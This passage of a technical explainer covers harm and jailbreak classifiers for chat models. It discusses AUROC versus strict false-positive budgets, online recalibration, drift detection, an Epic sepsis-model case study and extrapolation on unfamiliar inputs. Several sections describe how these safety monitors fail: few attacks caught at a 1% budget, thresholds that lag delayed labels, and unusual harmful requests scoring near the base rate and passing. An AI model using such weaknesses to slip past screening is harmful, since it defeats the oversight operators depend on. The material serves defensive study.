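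The researchers set thresholds to give a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts that real users had written. For a detector called MTK, the false-positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. With only 200 prompts, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%. Most of the other detectors also exceeded 5%. On a second set of real prompts, from WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model exceeded 5%.

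The Dolly threshold was too low because curated prompts got lower scores than prompts from real users, not because the sample was small. When the researchers fitted MTK's threshold to equally few real prompts, the false-positive rate was lower than with the Dolly threshold. The researchers had also used Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text when they built MTK and one other detector, so those two detectors were bound to give them especially low scores.

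Refitting the threshold on real prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the detector then caught far fewer attacks. On Llama-2, one of the chat models, it caught an average of 57.0% of attacks across the twelve families, down from 96.5% with the Dolly threshold. Much of the earlier success had come from using a threshold that also flagged about a quarter of the innocent users.

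Tehabsim and colleagues also used a stricter budget of 1%, which they consider closer to what a deployed system needs. The table shows results for Llama-3, with thresholds fitted to real users' prompts. Mean AUROC is the AUROC of each attack family against harmless prompts, averaged over the twelve families.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Attacks caught at a 1% budget | Attacks caught at a 5% budget |
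|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 20.0% | 64.6% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Improbability of the text | 0.595 | 16.0% | 23.3% |

MTK had the highest mean AUROC in the study, 0.962, but caught about one attack in six at the 1% budget. No detector based on the model's internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on any of the four chat models, the linear probe's best result.

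AUROC can be this misleading because it equals the true-positive rate averaged over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1% has a hundredth of the weight. A detector that caught nothing at false-positive rates up to 1%, and everything at higher rates, would have an AUROC of 0.99. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, avoid the problem by averaging over false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% on a logarithmic scale. The range from 0.1% to 1% then has half the weight, and the same detector would get 0.5. They prefer this to the true-positive rate at a single false-positive rate, which they found too noisy.

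*Beyond AUROC* reports one attack family whose detection rate changed sharply with the threshold. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%, because nearly all their scores lay just below the stricter threshold. An operator who saw only the family's AUROC of 0.942 would not have known that MTK missed almost nine in ten attacks at that threshold.

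The harmful examples used to build a detector also matter. When the researchers replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with examples resembling one attack family and refitted the threshold, detection of that family on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced average detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5% and didn't improve detection of the targeted family. An operator who adds examples of the latest attack therefore needs to recheck detection of all the others at the new threshold.

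The exact percentages at the 1% false-positive limit are uncertain. The researchers measured false positives on 500 harmless prompts, so 1% is five prompts. On Llama-3, the linear probe caught 41.6% of attacks while flagging only two harmless prompts, and it might have caught more with a threshold that allowed all five. However, the attackers in the study used published prompts and did not adapt to the detectors, so detection might be lower against attackers who do. The researchers also counted detected attack prompts rather than prevented harm, and many such prompts would not have produced anything dangerous.

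A strict budget does not always reduce detection this much. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 used a threshold that refused only 0.1% of WildChat, and about 1.4% of the attacks in some 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges succeeded against it. But that probe detects information about a few kinds of weapon, which ordinary users rarely discuss, and it reads the model's reply as well as the prompt. Its developers also trained it on synthetic data made for that subject, including disguised requests. The linear probe in *Beyond AUROC* had to separate every kind of harmful request from ordinary conversation after training on 1,600 prompts, none from the attack families in the test.

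## Keeping the probabilities accurate as conditions change

Any threshold an operator chooses suits the traffic they sampled, and traffic changes. In online training, the classifier changes with it. In each cycle, the classifier scores a request, the system acts on the score, someone finds out whether the request was harmful, and the operator's software uses that label to update the classifier.

### Updating after each label

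The simplest update adjusts one constant *b*, which the system adds to every logit. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to *b* is *s* − *y*, where *s* is the score and *y* is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. Gradient descent takes a small step against the slope:

new *b* = *b* − η(*s* − *y*), where η is the step size.

If the scores are too high on average, *s* − *y* is positive on average, so *b* falls until the error is gone. A systematic error always raises the loss on new labels, so the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects training to correct over- and underconfidence.

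After harm becomes ten times rarer, Classifier B's scores imply 714 harmful requests in 100,000, but there are only 100. Lowering *b* by about 2.3 divides all the odds by ten and corrects both of the classifier's scores. With a step size of 0.1, getting within 10% of the right odds takes about 25,000 labelled requests on average, because only about 25 of them are harmful. A larger step size is faster, but it makes *b* jump further after every harmful request.

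Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, update both parameters of Platt scaling, the stretch *a* and the shift *b*, after each label, while the classifier stays fixed. They measure success by regret, the difference between the method's total cross-entropy and that of the best fixed *a* and *b*, chosen with hindsight. If the raw scores lie between 0.01 and 0.99, one version of the method has a regret of at most 22*B* · ln(*BT*) after *T* cases, where *B* is the largest allowed value of √(*a*² + *b*²). The bound holds for any sequence of cases, however they drift.

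For rare harms, the bound becomes useful only after many requests. Moving from balanced data to traffic where one request in a thousand is harmful requires a *b* of −6.9, so *B* must be about 7. After 100,000 requests, the bound on the average regret is 0.021, which is more than the average loss of 0.008 for a forecaster who gives every request the correct base rate. After ten million requests, the bound is 0.0003. Actual regret is usually smaller than such worst-case bounds.

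Gupta and Ramdas tested online Platt scaling on simulated drift. In one test, the chance of a positive outcome alternated between 10% and 90% as a single feature increased, and the typical value of that feature moved steadily over 6,000 cases. They trained a classifier on the first 1,000. While the inputs still resembled those cases, the method left the scores almost unchanged. Later the classifier's errors had no simple pattern, and the method could do little except make the scores less confident. By the end the classifier was predicting the opposite of the truth, so the method learned a negative *a* and reversed the predictions. In another test, the base rate fell from 95% to 5%, and the method lowered the probabilities accordingly.

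### Recalibrating without losing discrimination

Online Platt scaling is only as good as the best two-parameter curve, which can itself be miscalibrated. The method in Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* (2022) makes no assumption about the curve's shape. It uses the old scores only to sort cases into groups, then forecasts for each new case the share of past cases in its group that were harmful. In Gupta and Ramdas's example, a forecaster's predictions between 0.7 and 0.8 have come true 85% of the time, so the next time the forecaster gives a number in that range, the method forecasts 0.85.

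Applied to Classifier C, the method would soon learn the correct scores of about 0.4 and 0.002. This removes the calibration part of C's squared error and keeps the refinement part, because requests that C scored differently stay in separate groups. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) states that, in general, the new forecasts beat the old ones by at least the old forecaster's calibration score, apart from an error that vanishes over time. If a classifier gives every request its own score, the operator has to group requests by score range, which loses any discrimination within a range.

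### Calibration against any sequence of outcomes

The cases so far involve drifting conditions. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved a stronger result for outcomes chosen by an adversary who knows the forecaster's method and all past forecasts. A forecaster who randomises can still make the average calibration error approach zero, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

A forecaster that doesn't randomise cannot guarantee calibration against an adversary. The adversary can make the outcome positive whenever the forecast is 0.5 or lower, and negative whenever it is higher. Every forecast is then at least 0.5 away from the frequency of positive outcomes among cases with that forecast. A randomising forecaster can avoid this because the adversary has to choose the outcome before seeing the random draw.

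One construction uses a grid of allowed forecasts, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For each value, the forecaster keeps a running total of outcome minus forecast. The total at 0 can't be negative and the total at 1 can't be positive, so the sign changes between two neighbouring values. Suppose 0.4 has a total of +10, meaning past forecasts of 0.4 were too low on average, and 0.5 has a total of −5. The forecaster says 0.4 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3. A positive outcome would worsen the first total and improve the second, and a negative outcome would do the reverse, but the two effects nearly cancel. The expected value of (total × change in total) is 1/3 × 10 × 0.6 − 2/3 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.33 after a positive outcome, and −1/3 × 10 × 0.4 + 2/3 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.33 after a negative one. This value is the same whichever outcome the adversary chooses, and it shrinks on a finer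 grid.

A finer grid also spreads the cases over more forecast values, so the total at each value is noisier relative to its number of cases. The overall calibration error is the sum, over all forecast values, of the gap between the implied and actual numbers of positive outcomes. For *m* grid values and *T* cases, Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, puts the error from the grid at about *T*/*m* and the error from noise at about √(*mT*). The best *m* is therefore about *T*^(1/3), and the overall error then grows as *T*^(2/3).

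Nobody improved the exponent of 2/3 for more than two decades, until *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) lowered it by an unspecified amount. The paper translates the problem into a game on a row of cells. One player picks an empty cell, and the other erases any minuses to its left and pluses to its right, then puts a plus or a minus in it. A plus marks a forecast value that has been too low in the past. The forecaster can correct this by using the same value again when the true probability is lower, so the second player can erase a plus when the first player picks a cell to its left. The calibration error is smaller if the second player can leave fewer signs on the board.

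Their proof showed that a better forecaster exists but gave no efficient way to run it. Zhang supplied an algorithm in July 2026, but its computation grows as *T*^3.5 for *T* cases, or about 10^21 steps for a million cases. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, October 2026) presents a better strategy for the game and the first explicit exponent below 2/3.

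| Setting | Growth of total error | Average error after a million cases, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Any sequence, Foster and Vohra's bound | *T*^0.6667 | 1.0% |
| Any sequence, bound of Dai and Fishelson | *T*^0.6629 | 0.95% |
| Worst sequence, no forecaster can do better than | *T*^0.5439 | 0.18% |
| Outcomes with a fixed probability | *T*^0.5 | 0.1% |

The lower bound in the third row also comes from Dagan and colleagues. For smooth calibration error, the measure from the theory of proper losses, Ji and Gu (2026) proved in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* that the worst-case total grows exactly as √*T*. GPT-6 Astra helped develop the proof. Their adversary shifts the probability of a positive outcome according to the forecaster's accumulated error, so that compensating for past errors adds further error. But a small smooth calibration error doesn't guarantee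 that a hard threshold keeps its meaning.

The improvement from 1.0% to 0.95% won't matter to an operator, but the theorem's conditions will. The theorem assumes that the adversary moves before seeing the current forecast, but an attacker who can query a harm classifier sees the score before deciding what to send. Random forecasts also make decisions random when the threshold lies between the two values the forecast is drawn from.

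### Adapting to the amount of drift

Most traffic is neither fixed nor adversarial. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments*, and, independently, Huang and colleagues found algorithms whose error depends on how much the outcome probability actually changes, even when the amount of change isn't specified in advance. If the probability is constant within each of *W* periods, the total error over *T* cases grows as √(*WT*), apart from logarithmic factors. With a million cases and three sudden changes, and therefore four periods, the average error is about 0.2%, compared with 0.1% for no change and 1% for the worst case.

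A second bound covers gradual drift. Let *C* be the sum, over all cases, of the distance between the outcome probability and its median. The total error is at most about √*T* + (*TC*)^(1/3). If the probability is on average 0.1 percentage points from its median, then over a million cases *C* is 1,000 and the average error is again at most about 0.2%.

Huang and colleagues achieve this by refining the grid only where the forecaster uses it. An interval of width *w* that the forecaster has used *N* times contributes a rounding error of about *Nw* and noise of about √*N*. The error and noise are equal when *N* is about 1/*w*², so the algorithm splits the interval in half at roughly that point. When the probability is stable, nearly all forecasts fall in a few narrow intervals, and little noise accumulates elsewhere. Liu and colleagues' results concern forecasts that ignore the inputs, whereas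 Huang and colleagues also cover calibration within groups. Neither set of bounds shows how well the methods would work on harm classifiers.

A forecaster that recalibrates a harm classifier should keep the information in the classifier's scores. In *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor*, Hu, Tian and Yang (2026) have the forecaster see the classifier's score for each case as a hint before issuing its own. Their algorithm needs about 1/ε³ cases to bring calibration error to at most ε while keeping squared error at most ε² above that of the original scores. They prove that this number is optimal up to a constant factor. For an ε of 1%, it is about a million cases, compared with about 100 million for the best earlier method. The algorithm can also be combined with calibeating, which doesn't guarantee calibration by itself, to get both guarantees at nearly the same rate.

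A calibration error of 1% is too large to be useful when only one request in a thousand is harmful. By the same formula, reducing the error to a tenth of that base rate, or 0.01%, would take about 10^12 cases. As with online Platt scaling, the guarantees are strongest when the predicted outcome is common.

Hu and colleagues tested the methods on a network that tells cats from dogs with 89.6% accuracy. They showed it the same 2,000 images 100 times, in varying order, and from halfway through they flipped each label with 20% probability.

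| Forecasts | Calibration error over the whole stream |
|---|---|
| Original network | 15.4% |
| Calibeating | 5.8% |
| New recalibration method | 1.2% |
| Calibeating, then recalibration | 1.3% |

Calibeating averages over all past labels, which may partly explain its remaining error. Consider a group of images in which 100% had the label "dog" before the change and 80% did afterwards. By the end of the stream, the average is 90%, so the forecast is still ten points too high. An operator could use only recent labels, but the forecasts would be noisier.

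In a second experiment, with 100 kinds of object and no drift, the new method reduced the calibration error from 23.3% to 3.1%, while accuracy fell from 65.5% to 64.4%. The theory doesn't cover that setting. In both experiments the forecaster received the correct label immediately after every forecast, which is much more feedback than an operator screening requests can expect.

### Adjusting the threshold directly

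An operator who only wants to control an error rate can move the threshold and leave the scores unchanged. Gibbs and Candès (2021) devised a simple rule for this in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. They wrote it for prediction sets, which are ranges meant to contain the true answer with a chosen probability, but it also works for controlling the rate of missed harm.

Suppose the operator wants to miss a share α of harmful requests. At step *t*, they set the threshold so that it would have missed a share α_*t* of past harmful requests. When the next harmful request arrives, let err_*t* be 1 if the system misses it and 0 if it catches it. Then

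α_(*t*+1) = α_*t* + γ(α − err_*t*),

where γ is the step size. After a miss, α_*t* falls and the threshold becomes stricter. After a catch, it relaxes slightly.

Adding up the updates over *T* harmful requests makes the intermediate values cancel, like the sections of a telescope sliding into each other:

α_(*T*+1) − α_1 = γ · (*T*α − total number of misses).

The left-hand side can't grow without limit. If α_*t* falls below 0, the system flags everything, so it can't miss and α_*t* rises. If α_*t* exceeds 1, the system flags nothing, so it misses and α_*t* falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Dividing by γ*T* gives

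|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γ*T*).

With a step of 0.005, a starting level of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the right-hand side of the bound is 0.905/50, or about 1.8 percentage points. An operator with a 10% target will therefore miss between 8.2% and 11.8% of harmful requests over that period, whatever the attackers do. Unlike conformal risk control, this bound doesn't require new cases to come from the same source as the sample. However, its guarantee is weaker for any single case because it holds only on average over the stream, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out.

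A stricter target doesn't tighten the bound. When the target and the starting level are both 1%, the bound is 2 percentage points, so the system could miss 3% of harmful requests and still satisfy it. Tightening the bound to 0.1 points with the same step size would take about 199,000 harmful requests.

Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on daily stock price movements, aiming for ranges that would contain the next value 90% of the time. They examined twelve stocks and highlighted four where a fixed method clearly failed. During the 2008 financial crisis, the fixed method's ranges for the mortgage company Fannie Mae missed far too often, while the adaptive rule stayed close to 90% when averaged over two-year periods. The adaptive rule also did well on the other eight stocks. A larger step makes the rule adapt faster but also makes the ranges swing between too narrow and too wide.

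In finance, the true value arrives the next day, but an operator screening requests learns about a missed harm only through an audit sample or a later report. Many of the updates the rule needs therefore never happen. If the rule receives labels only for harms that were caught, it records no misses and keeps relaxing the threshold. The rule is easier to use for false alarms, because reviewers see every flagged request and nearly all unflagged requests are harmless.

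### What an average over time leaves out

If outcomes alternate between 0 and 1, a forecaster who always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but has a squared error of 0.25 on every case, while anyone who noticed the pattern would have an error of zero. Because a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the process behind the outcomes, *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes that calibration alone can't distinguish expertise from an uninformative procedure. Gupta and Ramdas note that methods that ignore the inputs end up forecasting something close to the average of past outcomes, which is what Classifier A does on a stream of requests.

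The adaptive threshold has the same weakness. With Classifier A, it can meet a 10% limit on missed harm only by flagging every request about 90% of the time and none the rest of the time. This meets the limit on average, but whether a request is flagged doesn't depend on the request itself.

Errors can also cluster. If attacks arrive evenly, a system that misses all of them for one month and none for the next nine has a miss rate of 10%. Suppose attackers find a kind of request that scores lower than any earlier harmful request. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.005, each miss lowers α_*t* by 0.0045. If α_*t* starts at 0.1, the system misses 23 of these requests before α_*t* falls below zero and the system starts flagging everything.

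That count assumes that each label arrives before the next request. If the system screens 100,000 requests a day and labels take two weeks, it screens 1.4 million requests after the change before it can learn from any of them, however fast its learning algorithm is.

Some harms are unacceptable even once, such as an agent's command that permanently destroys the system it works on. In a planned run of 10,000 harmful cases, missing that command adds only 0.01 percentage points to the average miss rate. The update would make the threshold slightly stricter, but there would be no later cases to apply it to. The theorems assume that the sequence continues long enough for later successes to balance early mistakes, so they don't protect against an event that ends it.

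### A hospital score whose outcomes become known

Hospitals are a test case for what happens when labels do arrive. In 2018, Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, released a model that scores patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Sepsis usually becomes apparent within hours or days, so a hospital can compare the scores with which patients developed it.

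The first version was a logistic regression with static coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so it didn't learn from those outcomes. In 2021, an external validation by researchers at the University of Michigan found that the model ranked patients much less well than Epic had reported. Across several external studies, its AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, as *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports. One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a high score may have come too late to help.

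During the COVID-19 pandemic, the model raised more alerts at many hospitals even though they had fewer patients. The remaining patients were also sicker, so the alert count alone wasn't enough to tell whether the model was getting worse. That required data on the patients' outcomes.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital trains on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It outperformed the first version at all four, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

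| Health system | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The same score therefore means different things in different hospitals, even after local training. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of sepsis cases. Staff also cannot read the score as a percentage risk of sepsis. At Emory, only 14% of individual scores above 37 were followed by sepsis during the same stay.

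Wong and colleagues also found that doctors received between 24 and 69 alerts for every one that was followed by sepsis within four hours. They recommend that hospitals validate the model locally and suppress repeated alerts. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* covers five of Epic's models. It likewise found lower and more variable discrimination in practice than Epic had reported, and also calls for local checks.

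Known outcomes improve a model only if someone uses them. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version, years after external studies had found it poorly calibrated, while 95 used the second version in real time. The four health systems fine-tuned the second version on data from past patients before they switched it on, and it doesn't keep learning from new ones, so correcting for later drift would require another round of training.

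### Looking for drift without labels

When labels are late or missing, an operator can still monitor the scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this on two small models based on DeBERTa, a text-reading network, and two larger language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with an equal number from the start of the stream. For every possible cut-off, it computes the share of old scores and the share of new scores below that cut-off. The largest difference between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. The monitor raises an alarm if this statistic exceeds a level that harmless trial streams rarely reached.

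Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or published jailbreaks. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. The other runs all failed because of false alarms, not missed changes. With the shorter window, the average delay was about 40 prompts. For Llama Guard, the delay was 94 prompts for Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore, but 28 for prompts with machine-optimised strings attached.

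These figures don't show that the monitor can tell when a classifier is failing. Leong makes clear that the new prompts were mostly harmful and the old ones harmless, so the test measured how well the monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The alarm would have gone off even if the classifier had judged every new prompt correctly. Conversely, when Leong streamed 22 attacks that had fooled the DeBERTa classifier, the monitor failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs, because most of the attacks had scores like those of harmless prompts.

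The constructed changes were also much larger than most real ones. In one test, the DeBERTa monitor raised an alarm only when its statistic reached a difference of 0.292. A rise in the harmful share of traffic from 0.1% to 1% would change that statistic by at most 0.009, which is too small to distinguish from the noise in 100 scores. Methods that accumulate small deviations over time are more sensitive. In a simulation, one of them took about 930 prompts to detect a stream in which 4% of prompts were of the new kind. But in one of two runs on varied harmless traffic, the same method raised false alarms on nearly every stream.

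The main monitor also raised more false alarms on varied traffic. When Leong mixed general requests with code, creative writing and longer conversations, all of them harmless, the share of streams with a false alarm rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Refitting the alarm level on the mixed traffic brought that share down to 2.6%. Leong ran this test only on the DeBERTa classifier, so the increase may differ for other classifiers.

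After an alarm, the operator might try to adapt without new labels. One method gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new traffic, then refits the thresholds. To find the weights, Leong trained a logistic regression to tell old cases from new ones, using the classifier's internal representation of each text. The method failed for three of the four classifiers. The representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the regression could separate old from new perfectly, and every old case got the same minimum weight. This has the same effect as not reweighting at all, and an operator can't detect the failure from the system's output.

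Reducing the representations to 32 dimensions helped on the only kind of shift where Leong tested it. The refitted system outputs a set of possible verdicts that should include the right one 90% of the time. For Llama Guard, the share of sets that included the right verdict rose from 55.5% to 88.5%. However, all the old labelled cases were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful. Reweighting by resemblance is valid only if similar texts are equally likely to be harmful before and after the change, so this result doesn't show that the method would work on ordinary drift.

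No statistic computed from unlabelled inputs can remove that assumption. Suppose the inputs keep the same distribution, but some that used to be harmless are now harmful, perhaps because an attacker has taken over a popular software package or because the operator has changed the policy. Everything a monitor can compute from the unlabelled inputs, including the scores, then has the same distribution as before. Any test that uses only these quantities will raise an alarm as often as it would have without the change, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

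In the cats and dogs experiment by Hu and colleagues, for example, the images and the network's scores stayed the same when the researchers began flipping labels, so no amount of unlabelled data could have revealed the change. But the network's error rate rose from about 10% to about 26%, which an operator would very probably notice after checking the network's predictions against 100 random labels.

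*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around such checks. The system requests labels for a small random sample of recent cases and computes an upper bound on the current error rate that remains valid however often it is recomputed. While the bound is below a set limit, the system runs normally and may make low-effort corrections such as recalibration. If the bound exceeds the limit, the system stops deciding cases itself and hands them over, then retrains the model or returns to an earlier version. On two image benchmarks and a simulated stream, it almost never operated above the limit without triggering this fallback.

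Rare harms again require many labels. To show that the error rate is below one in a thousand, the operator needs about 3,000 labelled cases with no errors, and needs a new sample for each period. Lamaakal and colleagues reduce the labelling by requesting extra labels when signals from unlabelled data suggest drift. Those signals don't respond if the only change is in what counts as harm, so the operator also has to label randomly chosen cases when nothing seems wrong.

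## Inputs unlike the training data

When a request resembles nothing in a classifier's training data, its score depends on how the network extrapolates, because training never penalised mistakes on similar requests. The theory of proper losses does not cover such requests, because it concerns the average loss over cases like those in the training data. Auditors can find errors on these requests later, but only if their sample includes enough of them.

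Two papers seem to disagree about how networks extrapolate. One proves that scores become extreme far from the training data, and the other finds that they drift towards a constant. For harm classifiers, the drift is probably the bigger problem because the constant is usually low enough for a request to pass.

### Extreme scores far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes a positive input on unchanged. Its graph is a straight line with one bend, so a network of such units computes a function made of linear pieces. The pieces divide the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. For a classifier with one logit *z*, each region has its own fixed weights *v* and constant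 *a*, and inside it

*z*(*x*) = *v*·*x* + *a*,

where *v*·*x* is a weighted sum of the numbers that make up the input.

As the input *x* is multiplied by a growing number α, it moves along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one never returns to it, and because there are finitely many regions, the input eventually stays in one. From then on the logit is α(*v*·*x*) + *a*. Unless *v*·*x* is zero, the logit goes to positive or negative infinity as α grows, and the score approaches 1 or 0.

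Suppose *v*·*x* is 0.5 and *a* is −4.6. The score is 0.02 at α = 1, 0.60 at α = 10 and 0.99997 at α = 30. If *v*·*x* were negative, the score would approach 0 as α grew, whether or not the input was harmful. Temperature scaling slows the approach to 0 or 1 but doesn't prevent it. With *v*·*x* at 0.5 and a temperature of 3, the score is 0.97 at α = 30 and 0.9998 at α = 60.

Most current language models use smoother units than ReLU, such as GELU, but these can behave the same way. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained 15 small GELU networks to compute *x*² for *x* between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the outputs of 14 of them grew roughly linearly in both directions.

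Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem applies only when inputs can grow without limit. Images do not meet this condition, because every pixel has a minimum and a maximum value.

### Drift towards the best constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern for inputs made of many numbers, such as images and text. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions moved towards the best constant guess, the single output that would give the lowest training loss if the network ignored its input. For a harm classifier trained with cross-entropy, this guess is the share of training cases that are harmful.

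They trained networks on eight datasets and tested each on data that differed in a known way.

| Training data | Test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR10, small photos of ten kinds of object | Artificially corrupted photos |
| ImageNet, photos of 200 kinds of object | Sketches and artistic renditions |
| OfficeHome, product photos | Ordinary photos, clip art and art |
| Living-17, photos of living things | Other subtypes of the same classes |
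| Non-living-26, photos of objects | Other subtypes of the same classes |
| Skin lesion images | Patients from other countries |
| Photos of faces, to predict age | Blurred photos |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |

The researchers measured how much each test set differed from the training data by training a simple model to tell the two apart. The easier this was, the closer the main network's predictions tended to be to the best constant guess. This held for three loss functions and for both convolutional and transformer networks.

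The evidence is weaker for text than for images. Amazon reviews were the only text, and the researchers kept only those the network had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Networks are often less certain about cases they get wrong, so this selection alone could have produced some of the drift.

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to how the network's layers process unfamiliar inputs. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the result on. Training shapes the weights to respond to a few patterns common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so the product of weights and input is smaller than usual. The shortfall grows from layer to layer, until the output depends almost entirely on the biases. In the trained networks they examined, the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant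 guess.

They prove parts of this for simplified networks. If such a network is deep and wide, its output becomes small unless the features at each layer lie close to a single direction. The final bias depends only on the labels of the training cases nearest the decision boundary, and it matches the best constant guess if the mix of labels among those cases resembles the mix in the whole training set. Borderline requests probably include a larger share of harmful ones than ordinary traffic does, so a harm classifier's default score might be somewhat above the base rate.

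The paper also reports two exceptions. When the researchers altered images of digits to mislead a network, the internal signals grew larger and the predictions moved away from the constant. The same happened when they added speckled noise to photos of faces, although blurring the photos had moved predictions toward the constant. The network predicted higher ages for noisier faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unusual input can therefore still contain a strong version of something the network responds to.

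### When each account applies

A simplified final layer shows how both results can hold. Let the logit be *k* · *m* + *b*, where *m* is the evidence of harm that the network finds in a familiar request, *k* is the factor by which a strange version of the request multiplies that evidence, and *b* is the bias. If 1% of the training cases are harmful, a bias of −4.6 gives the base rate. Let *m* be 7.

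| Strength of the evidence (*k*) | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.4 | almost 1 |
| 1 (the familiar request) | 2.4 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | −1.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | −2.8 | 0.05 |
| 0 | −4.6 | 0.01 |

Hein and colleagues increase *k* by making the input larger, while Kang and colleagues reduce *k* by changing the input's content so that it no longer fits the weights.

Rocha and colleagues also conclude that both results are correct under their own conditions. They give three reasons why some networks converge to a constant: probabilities cannot exceed 1, normalisation layers limit the size of internal signals, and features fade when there are many input dimensions. The first reason doesn't address Hein and colleagues' theorem, which is about probabilities that approach 1. The second is incomplete, since Kang and colleagues found similar trends in networks without normalisation. The best-supported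 difference between the two results is that Hein and colleagues' theorem lets inputs grow without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues used images and text in their experiments and assumed inputs of limited size in their proofs.

Harm classifiers that read text are closer to the second case, because their inputs are tokens from a fixed vocabulary and can't be multiplied by 30. However, limited inputs can still produce extreme scores, as the altered digits and noisy faces show. Neither group tested a harm classifier, so the drift is likely in such classifiers but not established.

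### Why a strange harmful request passes

A score near the base rate is almost always below the threshold for blocking. By the cost rule, an operator whose threshold was below the base rate would rather block every request than allow every request, and no company could run a public service that way. So if a harmful request is so unusual that the classifier has no evidence about it, the system lets it through. A first stage that uses little compute can be an exception, because an operator might prefer to send all traffic to a second classifier than do no screening at all.

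Balancing the training data avoids the problem only until the scores are corrected for the base rate. If half of the training cases are harmful and the training data give no information about a request, the best guess is 0.5, which a threshold of 0.4 would flag. But if one request in a thousand is harmful in use, a familiar request with a raw score of 0.4 has only a 0.07% chance of being harmful, so this threshold would cause many false alarms. The operator can remove them by correcting the scores for the base rate, which divides the odds by 999. The correction also lowers the unfamiliar request's score from 0.5 to 0.001, so it passes, as it would have if the operator had trained on ordinary traffic.

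This default is correct when the classifier's only information about a request is that it came from this traffic, because the probability of harm is then the base rate. But the operator may also know that the request is strange, and strange requests may be riskier than average.

Suppose a million requests include 1,000 that are unlike the training data, of which 50 are harmful, and the classifier gives all 1,000 a score of 0.001. At that score, only one of them should be harmful, so the scores are too low by a factor of 50. This adds only about 0.00005 to the expected calibration error, and a random audit of 1,000 requests would include, on average, just one of the unusual ones.

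The default also looks like certainty, because a score of 0.001 means 99.9% confidence that the request is harmless. In Kang and colleagues' tests with many balanced classes, networks became less confident as their outputs drifted towards the constant, but the same drift can make a classifier for rare harms more confident. For networks that predict quantities, Rocha and colleagues consider a plausible constant more dangerous in some respects than a wildly wrong value, because it arouses less suspicion.

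### Training with a reward for abstaining

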